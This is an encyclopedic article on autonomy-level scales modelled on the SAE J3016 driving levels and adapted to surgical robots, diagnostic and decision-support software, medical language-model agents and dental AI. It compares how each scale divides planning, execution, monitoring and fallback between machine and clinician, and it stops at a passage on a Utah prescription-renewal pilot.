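# Autonomy level scales in medicine and finance modelled on the SAE driving levels

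## What the SAE driving levels define and how a level is assigned

An autonomy level scale is a numbered scheme that classifies automated systems by how a task is divided between a machine and the people around it. The best known, SAE J3016, covers cars and trucks. It has six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation), and the level depends on who drives, who watches the road and who takes over when the system cannot continue. Since 2017, researchers have proposed similar scales for surgical robots, diagnostic software and software agents in clinics. Staged or graded automation in insulin delivery, sedation, investment and credit developed separately, under each field's own rules. In all these fields, people must decide who has authority over a decision that a machine helps to make, and the driving levels are the usual model for expressing the answer as a number.

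The levels grew out of a legal study, although SAE now calls them technical, not legal. In July 2013 the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published a report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation that divided automation into five levels. A task force at SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for the car and aerospace industries, reviewed the report, talked to BASt and largely adopted its levels. The task force added a sixth level for full automation, changed the names to fit, wrote supporting definitions and published the result as J3016 in January 2014. SAE International (2016) revised the text but kept the level names, numbers and functional distinctions. Another revision followed in June 2018.

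The current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (April 2021), which SAE wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO published a technically equivalent version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, in August 2021 as PAS 22736. No newer edition has appeared, but DIN, the German standards body, lists a revision project that began on 8 August 2023, and BSI, its British counterpart, lists the 2021 text as current but under review.

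### The basic terms

The dynamic driving task is what a driver does from moment to moment to operate a vehicle in traffic. SAE International divides it into six parts: steering; accelerating and braking; watching the surroundings and recognising what is there; responding to it; planning manoeuvres such as a lane change; and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals or gestures. For someone driving to the dentist, the task includes holding the lane, spotting a cyclist, braking for her and indicating before a turn. Strategic decisions, such as which dentist to visit, when to leave and what route to take, fall outside the task. SAE treats them as the user's even where navigation software makes some of them.

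The operational design domain is the set of conditions that a system's makers designed it for, such as road type, weather, time of day, speed or region. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Each feature has a single domain, which can combine several conditions, and all of them must hold at once.

Fallback is the response when a system fails or reaches the edge of its domain. Either a person resumes driving, or a person or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A car stopped on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights flashing is in this condition, and a car stopped in its lane can be too when nothing better is available. A system may be able to drive without being able to perform the fallback.

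A system that cannot perform the fallback itself depends on a fallback-ready user. This person must be qualified and able to drive, and does not have to watch the road while the system drives, but must respond when the system issues an alert, called a request to intervene. The person must therefore be "receptive", which SAE distinguishes from monitoring with the example of a telephone that you can notice ringing without having watched it. Since 2021, the fallback-ready user may also be somewhere else and drive the vehicle over a wireless link.

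### Five questions and a traffic jam

A level applies to a feature, meaning one function of a driving system under particular conditions, not to the whole vehicle. SAE's recurring example is a feature that drives in slow, dense traffic on a controlled-access freeway.

1. Does the system perform either the steering or the speed control on a sustained basis? The feature keeps its distance from the car ahead, so it is at least SAE Level 1.
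2. Does it perform both at the same time? It also steers, so it is at least SAE Level 2.
3. Does it also do the watching and responding? The manufacturer designed it to notice a car cutting in, or a box in the road, and to deal with either unaided. That makes it at least SAE Level 3. Had the manufacturer counted on the driver to catch what the system misses, the feature would have stayed at SAE Level 2.
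4. Does it also perform the fallback? The feature comes upon a crash scene that it cannot handle and issues a request to intervene. The person in the driver's seat takes over and steers around the wreck. The answer is no, and the feature is SAE Level 3.
5. Does it work only within an operational design domain? It does, but by now the answer changes nothing, because this question only separates SAE Level 4 from SAE Level 5.

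The full set of answers looks like this.

| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
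| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Most real disputes are about the third and fourth questions. General Motors' Super Cruise is classed as SAE Level 2, or "partial" automation, even though it steers and controls speed while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explained in a 2021 interview with SAE International that it is Level 2 because it does not recognise everything that matters on the road and does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, so the driver has to pay attention throughout. A camera therefore monitors the driver's face, and the system turns itself off if the driver's attention lapses.

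The threshold on the fourth question is "always", so a feature that needs the human even sometimes is SAE Level 3. Some traffic-jam features, for example, can pull onto a free shoulder by themselves but need the human on a bridge without one. In Wendling's other example, the level depends on who does the driving. A driverless vehicle is stuck behind a double-parked car and has to cross a solid double line to get past. If a person in the operations centre drives it round with a joystick, the vehicle is SAE Level 3. If the same person sends it instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself, it is SAE Level 4.

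With the fourth answer, the user loses a duty and also some power to override the system, although none of the five questions covers override. An SAE Level 3 system must hand over as soon as the user asks, since the user may have felt a fault that the system does not monitor. An SAE Level 4 system may delay the handover, for example in the middle of a tight curve, and its makers may leave out any means for a passenger to drive.

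### Rules that borrowers tend to miss

Manufacturers assign the levels. According to SAE International, no complete test or set of tests can establish or verify a feature's level, because the level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do and what role it gave the user. The level does not depend on whether the user fulfils that role. The standard gives the example of a user who has improperly fallen asleep in the driver's seat while an SAE Level 3 feature is driving. That person can no longer respond but is still the fallback-ready user, and the feature is still SAE Level 3. Similarly, an SAE Level 5 feature does not drop to SAE Level 4 because it meets a road it cannot handle, and an SAE Level 4 prototype does not become SAE Level 2 because a test driver supervises it during trials.

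An SAE level records a claim about a feature's design. It does not measure how often the feature fails or how people behave when it does. The level is easy to mistake for a test result because a number from 0 to 5 looks like a score.

SAE tries to block that reading with a second rule, that the levels are nominal and not ordinal. A nominal scale only names categories, as blood groups do. An ordinal scale also ranks them, as a triage scale ranks patients by urgency. According to SAE the sequence from 0 to 5 implies no ranking by merit, by technical sophistication or by order of deployment. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at SAE Level 4 for decades, whereas an SAE Level 3 feature that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. Fractions are out too. Suppliers like to advertise "Level 2-Plus", to which Wendling's answer was ["There are no in-betweens!"](#)

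Calling the SAE levels nominal is somewhat too strict. Each of the five questions builds on the one before, and SAE itself says its revision of the BASt levels has a "step-wise progression". The levels plainly form a sequence in how much of the driving the system does, but they do not rank quality, safety or difficulty. Whether the scales in other fields form an order even in this narrow sense must be tested separately.

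The SAE levels combine a system's role with the conditions under which it performs that role. SAE acknowledges that the two are independent and says it combined them for simplicity. An accurate description needs both the level and the operational design domain, because "SAE Level 4" alone could mean a valet-parking function or a taxi that serves a whole city centre. The same car may also operate at different levels during a single trip, using SAE Level 1 cruise control, then an SAE Level 3 traffic-jam feature, then SAE Level 4 parking.

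The levels are also technical, not legal. Words such as "driver" and "operate" may mean something else in a statute, and SAE discourages loose use of "control" because courts and engineers use the word so differently. Lawmakers still draw on the levels, and one of SAE's stated purposes is to help settle the scope of laws and regulations. China's mandatory safety standard, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, applies to systems that it likewise numbers level 3 and level 4. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026) reports that these systems must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. The level determines which vehicles the rule covers, but the regulator sets the safety requirement, and J3016 contains no similar one.

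SAE International counts only sustained performance of part or all of the dynamic driving task, so much that people would call automation falls outside the taxonomy. Blind-spot warnings only inform the driver. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. Even ordinary cruise control is Level 0, because it holds a speed without responding to other traffic. This restriction makes the levels awkward to apply to medical software, much of which only alerts or advises.

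SAE has dropped the word "autonomous", though the medical scales mostly kept it. In robotics the word meant having the ability and authority to decide independently, but casual use broadened it to mean just "automated", and it obscured whether a vehicle depends on outside help. In law, "autonomy" means self-government, which no driving system has, since even the most advanced one follows its algorithms and obeys its users' commands.

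### The person who need not watch

SAE Level 3 is the weak point of the scheme because it frees the user from supervising but still relies on that user to take over when needed. A person absorbed in a film may have to understand and drive through an unfamiliar traffic situation that the system cannot handle. SAE requires the system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request to intervene, but gives no exact figure.

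At SAE Level 3, the user must also react to evident faults in the vehicle, even without a request to intervene. In one of SAE's examples, a tyre suddenly blows out in stop-and-go traffic, and the user feels the car pull to the left and steers it to the shoulder. This is demanding for a user who was allowed to look elsewhere. The vehicle may have a backup that stops it in its lane if the user does nothing, but SAE places this backup outside the taxonomy and does not require it for Level 3.

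SAE replies that J3016 describes roles and imposes no requirements. Classifying a feature as SAE Level 3 shows how its makers divided the work between driver and system, but does not indicate whether the feature is safe. Wendling went further in her interview with SAE International, saying that handing over to the driver in a safety-critical and time-critical situation "doesn't make sense". She said the system has to manage every such situation itself and hand over afterwards, and that Germany had already put this principle into law. A separate standard, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2026), sets detailed requirements for SAE Level 3 motorway systems and also covers user awareness.

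This is a fair defence of the document, because a taxonomy without SAE Level 3 would have no place for features that manufacturers build. But it does not answer the objection to the arrangement itself. Under the rule about the sleeping user, the level stays the same whether or not a working fallback exists at that moment, so the number is no assurance that there is one. A hospital that copies SAE Level 3 also copies the assumption that a person will be ready to take over, with a clinician in the driver's role.

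### Why other fields took up the template

Part of the SAE levels' appeal was their prominence. The United States Department of Transportation used the six levels in its federal policy on automated vehicles, according to Truckinginfo's *SAE International Clarifies Levels of Driving Automation in New Chart*, and by 2021 SAE International was describing J3016 as the industry's most-cited reference. A researcher explaining a surgical robot to a regulator could refer to a scale the regulator had probably already seen.

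The standard's stated purposes are to clarify the human role while automation is running, help lawmakers define scope, give engineers a framework for specifications and provide a shorthand that saves time. SAE International intended it for engineers, lawyers and journalists. A medical regulator could also want all of these things, with a clinician in place of the driver. The core of the scheme (who acts, who watches, who takes over) is not specific to driving.

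However, the six level numbers spread more easily than the definitions and rules behind them, which take up 41 pages. Kim (2026) observes that the language of the SAE levels does not account for audiences beyond technical experts. Wendling more or less agreed, saying that J3016 is an engineering standard not really aimed at the general public, and that to follow how its definitions fit together "you sort of have to be a geek". The surgical scale of 2017 also has six levels, 0 to 5. But a car that cannot continue can usually stop, for example on the hard shoulder, and surgery has no obvious equivalent because a surgeon usually cannot stop halfway through an operation.

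## Surgical robots and their six-level scale

Yang, Cambias and colleagues brought the driving levels to surgery in *Medical robotics* (2017), a two-page editorial in the journal *Science Robotics*. They noted that cars had defined levels of automation while medical robots had none, and proposed six. Most of the twelve authors were robotics researchers, but the group included a neurosurgeon and a science fiction writer. The editorial grew out of a discussion meeting in February 2016. The authors wanted to stimulate debate and called the levels "one possible framework". The editorial gives each level a name, a short definition and an example or two, but no rules comparable to J3016's for assigning a level.

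| Yang level | Robot | Human | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows commands | Controls every movement | Teleoperated robot, including one that scales the surgeon's hand movements |
| 1, robot assistance | Gives mechanical guidance or support | Keeps continuous control | Surgical robot with "virtual fixtures", software limits on where an instrument can go |
| 2, task autonomy | Performs a specific task by itself | Starts the task, monitors it and intervenes as needed | Robot that sews a running suture where the surgeon has indicated |
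| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates strategies for a task and performs it | Selects a strategy or approves the robot's choice | Powered prosthetic leg that senses the wearer's wish to move and adjusts |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises, as a qualified doctor | "Robotic resident" that operates under an attending surgeon |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Has no necessary role | Robot capable of every procedure that a general surgeon performs |

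The step from Yang Level 1 to Yang Level 2 is the clearest. At Yang Level 1 the surgeon controls every movement, while at Yang Level 2 the surgeon gives a command and watches the robot carry it out. Yang et al. regarded Yang Level 5 as science fiction.

### Supervision and the choice of plan

A vehicle at SAE Level 4 needs nobody to watch it, but a robot at Yang Level 4 operates under a qualified doctor, as a surgical trainee does. Yang and colleagues wrote that the treating physician is still in control to a significant extent at Levels 1 to 4. A hospital manager who knew only the driving levels might wrongly conclude that the surgeon in charge of a "Level 4" robot could leave the room.

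Yang Level 3 depends on who selects or approves the plan, which none of SAE's five questions covers. SAE can leave out the choice of route, but a surgical scale has to include the plan, because deciding how much bone to remove, or where to cut, is a large part of a surgeon's work. As a result, the scale measures different things at different levels. Up to Yang Level 2, the number depends mainly on who moves the instrument, and from Yang Level 3 on who makes the decisions. Software that draws up a complete plan for a surgeon to carry out by hand doesn't clearly fit any level, although it makes more of the decisions than a suturing robot does.

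Supervision also falls and then rises again across the levels. The surgeon monitors the robot at Yang Level 2, a Yang Level 3 robot can work "without close oversight", and a doctor supervises again at Yang Level 4. The prosthetic leg illustrates its level poorly, since the wearer neither compares strategies nor approves one. The definitions also omit fallback almost entirely. A surgeon "intervenes as needed" at Yang Level 2, but the definitions do not specify who must notice the trouble or what safe state the robot should adopt in the meantime.

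The scale has no operational design domain, a difficulty Yang and colleagues recognised. They saw the "practically limitless" range of tasks, environments, technologies and risks in medical robotics as the main difference from cars, so Level 3 could mean something quite different for a robot that helps at home than for one that performs surgery. A Yang level without a named task is therefore even less informative than an SAE level without its domain.

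They also foresaw a gap in regulation. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices but leaves the practice of medicine to the medical profession. A robot at Yang Level 5, and possibly at Yang Level 4, would be a device that practises medicine. They suggested that the FDA could certify the safety of the design while the profession licensed the robot, as it does human surgeons. Most surgical robots reach the American market by the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Highly autonomous robots may instead need premarket approval, the strictest route. An industry survey cited in the editorial put the average cost of bringing a device to market at $94 million by that route, against $31 million under 510(k).

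### Four functions behind one number

In the same year, the International Electrotechnical Commission published a more careful description of autonomy in IEC TR 60601-4-1, a technical report that gives guidance on medical electrical equipment with a "degree of autonomy". Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, explain that the report describes this degree through four functions: generating an option (a possible course of action), selecting an option, executing it, and monitoring how it goes. For each function, one can ask whether the human or the machine does the work. The answers form a profile, in which a system can do a great deal of one function and none of another.

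Tamás Haidegger, a robotics researcher at Óbuda University in Budapest, helped to turn this into a single scale for surgery, in work that goes back to a 2019 article on surgical autonomy. The Haidegger scale also has six levels, from no autonomy to full autonomy, and their names match Yang's except at Level 3, which Haidegger calls "supervised autonomy" and Yang calls "conditional autonomy". At Haidegger Level 2, the surgeon has to detect and handle adverse events. From Level 3 upwards, according to Nagy and Haidegger, the robot has to detect them and either resolve them or send the surgeon a request to take over. This is much closer to SAE's questions about monitoring and fallback than anything in the 2017 editorial.

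Nagy and Haidegger thought the autonomy level was insufficient by itself, so they added two scales, each from 1 to 5, for the complexity of the environment and of the task. The environment scale runs from a training model that barely resembles a body to living tissue that moves naturally. The task scale runs from moving pegs on a board to stopping acute bleeding. Together, the two scales partly serve as an operational design domain, and they distinguish a robot that sutures silicone from one that sutures a moving bowel.

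Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) make the clearest use of the four functions in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*. They criticised the IEC report for focusing on technical metrics and neglecting how surgeons and robots work together. Their scale, Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR), combines Yang's levels with later work, including Haidegger's, and each level divides the four functions differently.

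| LASR level | Generates the plan | Selects the plan | Executes | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| 1, robot assistance | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with the robot's help | Surgeon, with the robot's help |
| 2, task autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Robot | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| 4, high-level autonomy | Robot | Robot, with the surgeon's approval | Robot | Robot |
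| 5, full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |

The functions pass to the robot in a fixed order, so LASR does form a sequence, at least on paper. Its boundary between Levels 3 and 4 also differs from Yang's: a robot that picks one plan by itself and waits for the surgeon to approve it is at Yang Level 3 but meets the planning condition for LASR Level 4.

When its uncertainty exceeds the limits of guaranteed safety, a LASR Level 4 robot may prompt the surgeon to step in, but Lee's definition requires it to be able to finish the operation even if the surgeon does nothing. An SAE Level 4 vehicle in a comparable position may stop instead.

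### Classifying a bone-milling robot

The TSolution One, made by the American company Think Surgical, prepares bone in knee and hip surgery. Lee and colleagues describe it in enough detail to examine it on each of the four functions.

1. Generate. Planning software designs a procedure to fit the patient's anatomy, so the robot system generates the option.
2. Select. The surgeon reviews the plan and decides whether the robot should carry it out.
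3. Execute. The robot mills the bone automatically.
4. Monitor. The robot tracks its own work, as LASR assumes of any robot at this level, but the surgeon also watches the screen and the cutting tool to make sure that the system is operating properly. The function is shared.

Under LASR this makes the robot Level 3, the rating Lee and colleagues gave it. It is also Yang Level 3, because a human approves a strategy that the machine produced. Whether it meets Haidegger Level 3 is less certain. That level's name, "supervised autonomy", fits well, but the robot would also have to recognise unexpected events, and the surgeon's duty to watch the cutter suggests that the manufacturer does not rely on the robot to do so.

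Applying SAE's questions by analogy gives a lower level. The robot performs all the motion, which corresponds to controlling both steering and speed, but the surgeon must do some of the watching and responding. That makes the robot equivalent to SAE Level 2, the same level as Super Cruise. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 article on the future operating room, assigns a higher level. It calls active bone milling a "level-4 action" because the robot removes tissue under supervision once the surgeon has validated the plan. The same kind of machine can therefore be classified as Level 2, 3 or 4, even when people agree on what it does.

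The AquaBeam, a robot from Procept BioRobotics, removes prostate tissue with a jet of water after the surgical team has completed a treatment map from camera and ultrasound images. Lee and colleagues rated it LASR Level 2, the level at which the surgeon has to supply the information for the plan. The AquaBeam and the TSolution One both cut by themselves under a surgeon's supervision, but they differ in who draws up the plan, and much of that work may be finished before the cutting begins.

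### What the FDA has cleared

The bone mill and the water jet are exceptions among cleared robots. Lee and colleagues searched two FDA databases of decisions since January 2015 and a register of device models, with the last search in December 2023. They screened 37,981 records, read 6,445 reports in full, and identified 49 surgical robots after grouping the versions of each product. One researcher did the screening and checked it on separate days, using FDA summaries and manufacturers' websites. They counted a device as a surgical robot only if it had a powered mechanism that moves or positions an invasive instrument, which ruled out robotic radiotherapy and most navigation systems.

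Of the 49 robots, 42 (86%) were at LASR Level 1, four (8%) at Level 2 and three (6%) at Level 3. None was at Level 4 or 5. *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI* (Prat, Francos and colleagues, 2026) repeated the figure of roughly 6% at Level 3 and reported that no commercial system had reached a higher level.

The three robots at LASR Level 3 plan and carry out bone milling, prostate biopsy and hair follicle harvesting. A hair-transplant robot therefore ranks above every robot that a surgeon controls during abdominal surgery. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their levels do not fully classify risk, because risk depends on the procedure.

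They also see a trend towards greater autonomy, but the evidence is thin. The FDA first cleared two of the three Level 3 robots in 2011 and the third in 2015, so no robot joined the top group in the last eight years of the period. Most of the evidence comes from Level 2, where three of the four robots arrived in 2017 or later. The figures on testing are perhaps more useful. Only 19 of the 49 robots were submitted with clinical test data, but these included all three at Level 3 and three of the four at Level 2, compared with 13 of the 42 at Level 1.

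The 86% at LASR Level 1 can't be compared directly with Yang's Level 1, because the LASR level is broader. Yang and colleagues placed teleoperated robots at Level 0, even those with motion scaling, because the output is still the movement the surgeon wanted. Lee and colleagues reserved Level 0 for operations without a robot and listed teleoperation among their examples of Level 1. In the da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, the instruments follow the hands of a surgeon sitting at a console, so it is Level 0 on Yang's scale and Level 1 on Lee's. Under Yang's definitions, Lee's 42 robots would be split between Levels 0 and 1, but the published total does not show how many would be at each. The FDA's terminology is closer to Yang's. Since 2015 it has preferred "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to "surgical robots", on the grounds that the devices need the surgeon's direct and continuous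 control.

The percentages also count products rather than operations. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025. The share of robotic operations performed at LASR Level 1 is probably well above 86%.

### Robots that learned from demonstrations

Research robots have gone further than the cleared ones, though so far only on animals and animal tissue. The best-known recent case is SRT-H, a system from Johns Hopkins and Stanford universities that Kim, Chen and colleagues tested on gallbladder removal (*SRT-H*, 2025). It has two learned programs, one above the other. The upper one uses the view of the scene to generate an instruction in ordinary language, either the next task or a correction such as moving the left gripper closer. The lower one converts the instruction into movements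 of the robot's arms.

The system learned to correct itself from its training demonstrations. According to the project page, *SRT-H* (2025), the team recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some, the demonstrator deliberately put the robot into a bad position, for example with a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover. The team then ran the system on eight gallbladders it had never encountered, all outside the body, and it succeeded on all eight without human intervention. In one recorded recovery, the clip applier reached for both tubes at once, and the upper program redirected it to one.

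ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* reported 17 steps in each trial and an average of about six self-corrections per procedure. The headline overstates the result, because the experiment covered only the clipping and cutting part of the operation. The robot was also slower than a human surgeon, according to Electronics360. All eight trials succeeded, but a sample that small is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. The self-corrections are the more impressive finding, because they show that the robot was not merely replaying a recorded motion.

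Kim and colleagues call the result "step-level autonomy", which is not a level on any of the scales above. The robot detects its own small errors, so it partly meets the requirements of Haidegger Level 3. It is harder to place under LASR, because it chooses its actions from moment to moment and never presents a patient-specific plan that a surgeon could select or revise. Generating, selecting and executing a plan are easy to tell apart in a robot that mills bone to a drawing, but they are largely combined in a learned system.

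Living animals are a harder test because their tissue bleeds and moves as they breathe. In January 2022, before SRT-H, the same Johns Hopkins laboratory reported that its Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) had performed laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery on a live pig under human supervision, as ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery* describes. STAR relied on hand-engineered planning and on markers to guide it. In September 2026, Yee and colleagues in Seoul reported that a learned system had removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits. They trained the robot on 849 demonstrations, which they recorded on four other rabbits using sensors attached to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments.

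The surgeon still had to tell the robot which of the operation's four phases it was in (approach and grasp, lift, approach for the cut, cut). The team had built software to recognise the phase from the video, but it failed with the endoscope used on the live animals. The electric current for cutting flowed only if the robot's request passed five checks, one of which was a switch the operator controlled. Yee and colleagues disclaim full autonomy and use the term "shared autonomy". Because the surgeon chose each phase and the robot carried it out, Yang Level 2 is the nearest fit, even though the robot cut living tissue.

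A robot can have more than one level, as SAE's rule about features implies. LASR rates a whole device by its most autonomous capability, so a system with one automated task ranks at Level 2 even if the surgeon does everything else by hand. *Modular magnetic soft robotic catheter enables visualized intervention in the pancreatobiliary tree* (2026) takes SAE's approach and assigns two levels to one robot. The operator steers the catheter remotely through the bile and pancreatic ducts, within limits that the software enforces. At the papilla, the small opening through which the ducts drain into the gut, the operator picks the target and starts a routine, and the catheter aligns and inserts itself. The operator supervises and can override it at any time, which is a sensible precaution because the image detector found only 76% of its targets in a test set of 3,200 images.

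If the operator interrupts the routine, the catheter goes into a safe hold. The routine can then resume after a check, the operator can return to remote steering, or the magnet can be moved clear of the operating field. This hold is about as close as a surgical robot comes to SAE's minimal risk condition, and it is possible because threading a catheter can be paused.

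## Level scales proposed for diagnostic and decision-support software

Unlike a surgical robot, most medical software doesn't move anything. It produces an output, such as a label on a scan, a risk score or a suggested dose, that affects the patient only when somebody acts on it. SAE's criteria for steering and speed have no obvious counterpart here. The researchers who adapted the levels kept the criteria for monitoring and fallback, and replaced driving with the clinical decision. Their levels depend on whether a clinician makes the decision, checks it or never sees it.

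### Who decides and who is the backup

Danielle Bitterman, Hugo Aerts and Raymond Mak proposed an early scale of this kind in 2020, in a comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They thought the usual division of medical AI at the time, into assistive and autonomous, was too coarse. In *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a summary on a Harvard programme's website, they describe their alternative as a "risk-based model" meant to inform regulation and clinical evaluation.

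A system's Bitterman level depends on who monitors for medical events and responds to them, whether a backup decision-maker is expected and available, and how narrow the medical domain, health system and patient population are. These criteria closely match SAE's last three questions. The software presents data at Bitterman Level 1 and supports a decision at Level 2, but the clinician makes the judgement at both levels. At Level 3 the software decides and a clinician stands by as backup. Level 4 software has no backup clinician but works only in a limited domain, and Level 5 software works in any medical setting. Bitterman and her co-authors thought Level 5 unlikely in the near term, because developers would have to repeat the clinical evaluation for each new domain and population.

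The condition about the domain is easy to overlook. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* restates the three determinants but places IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease, at "full automation", the most advanced level. By Bitterman's definition, IDx-DR cannot be higher than Level 4 because it does one job on one kind of photograph.

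*Levels of Autonomy & Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) proposes a scale of five levels, starting from 0. Its main example is drug dosing. Some of the researchers had built the AI Clinician, a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure.

| Festor level | Software | Clinician | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
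| 0 | None | Gives standard care | Human |
| 1 | Recommends a dose | Chooses whether to look at it and whether to follow it | Human |
| 2 | Changes the dose | Checks continually and can take over | Human |
| 3 | Changes the dose and asks for help when uncertain | Available as backup but not watching | AI |
| 4 | Changes the dose | Provides no backup | AI |

The driving example for Festor Level 1 is a satellite navigation system that suggests a route. A car with only navigation would be at SAE Level 0, but Festor and colleagues needed an extra level because clinical software mostly provides advice.

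The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3, where the clinician stops watching. From Level 3 up, the software has to recognise when its own output might be wrong, which is technically demanding. The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 is less clear. In the table, the software "suggests" at Level 1 and "makes decisions" at Level 2, but under the accompanying text a Level 2 system may also issue recommendations that a human then administers. Two people could therefore easily assign the same program to different levels.

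The last column uses one heading for both who makes the final decision and who bears the responsibility. It is plausible as an account of who decides but much less so as an account of who is responsible, because nobody can sue a program or strike it off a medical register, and at Level 3 the doctor whom the software calls may end up making the decision.

A Festor level is also a poor guide to how hard a system is to check. Developers usually train a stroke detector by supervised learning, on scans that people have already labelled, so they can compare its answers with known ones. The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning to look for the sequence of treatments that leads to the best eventual outcome, which may differ from what doctors did. Doctors do not agree on the best treatment for sepsis. Large volumes of fluid can improve the heart's output at once but harm the kidneys hours or days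 later, and the patient's final outcome may be weeks away. Both programs would be at Festor Level 1 if they only showed their output to a doctor, but trusting them requires very different evidence.

### Language models, agents and dental software

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are harder to place on a single level because one model can explain a test, summarise a record and draft an order. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines its levels by what the model may do and illustrates them with example requests.

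- Ye Level 0: the model informs but gives no personal advice ("What is MRI?").
- Ye Level 1: it extracts or combines information, such as the medication list in a discharge note.
- Ye Level 2: it recommends but does not act, for instance on whether an MRI scan is appropriate for this patient.
- Ye Level 3: it plans and uses other software under supervision. It might assemble earlier results, draft an order and put it in a queue for a clinician to sign.

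The scale is meant to match tests to a model's role. A high score on a medical licensing exam is some evidence that a model is fit for Ye Level 0, but very little evidence that it is fit to draft orders. For that role, evaluators should look at how safely the model uses its tools and whether they can audit what it did. The unsolved problems of each level carry over to the levels above it, so a model that invents facts at Level 0 will also invent them in a draft order. The highest level is supervised action, so the scale does not cover models that act alone.

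*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does include that level. The paper surveys agents, mainly in medical imaging. These are programs that pursue a goal over several steps and call on other software to do so. Its scale draws on the driving levels and on surgical robotics but has only three levels. At Zhu Level 1, the agent answers queries or fills in a report template, and a clinician confirms every decision. At Zhu Level 2, it breaks a task into parts and runs the tools itself, and the clinician reviews the result before anyone acts on it. At Zhu Level 3, it runs a whole workflow, from checking the image to scheduling the follow-up, and calls a human only for exceptions. Zhu and colleagues believe no current system fully achieves Level 3.

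A clinician makes the final decision at both of the lower Zhu levels. The agent takes more initiative at the second, but only the step to Level 3 shifts any authority to it. The increase in initiative could still matter a great deal in practice, since a doctor who receives a finished diagnosis may check it less carefully than one who asked for each piece.

The dental scale is the closest to J3016 in how carefully levels are assigned. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, rates each function of a product separately. In his example, software that outlines the anatomy on a scan for a dentist to confirm is at Shujaat Level 2, while the robotic guidance that later follows the approved drilling path is at Level 3. He also replaces SAE's operational design domain with a "clinical operating domain", which covers the setting, the type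 of patient, the procedure, the imaging available, the contraindications and how long an action remains reversible.

| Shujaat level | What the software may do | Clinician's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0, human-controlled | Nothing independently | Does everything |
| 1, assistive | Highlight findings, help with records | Supervises continuously |
| 2, advisory | Recommend | Approves or rejects before anything happens |
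| 3, conditional | Carry out a set task that the clinician has started | Supervises and can interrupt |
| 4, high | Start and complete a workflow of several steps | Reviews at checkpoints and handles exceptions |
| 5, full | Perceive, decide and act from end to end | Has no real-time part; institutions oversee afterwards |

Shujaat regards Level 3 as the turning point because the software starts to act on the clinical environment instead of only providing information. His Level 5 differs sharply from SAE's because it allows only a "highly restricted" domain, such as a mobile unit offering simple treatment in remote places. Bitterman would put such a unit at Level 4.

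Little is known about whether different raters would assign the same level to the same software. Festor and colleagues report no test of this. Ye and colleagues recommend measuring agreement between clinicians who score a model's answers, which is different from agreement on the model's level. Zhu provides definitions and examples but no procedure for assigning a level. Shujaat supplies a checklist, with a rule that the highest level of delegated execution decides when the criteria conflict. He calls the checklist preliminary and leaves agreement between raters to future work. Raters may find it hard to separate the levels in his examples, where software that detects disease on dental X-rays appears at both Level 1 and Level 2, depending on whether it only marks the image or offers an analysis.

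*Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* applied an older scale, by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, to 43 studies and could assign a level in only 24. This suggests that published descriptions often leave out what a rater needs to know, though the review did not test whether raters would agree.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which software from Doctronic handles prescription renewals. State and federal laws technically do not allow this, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

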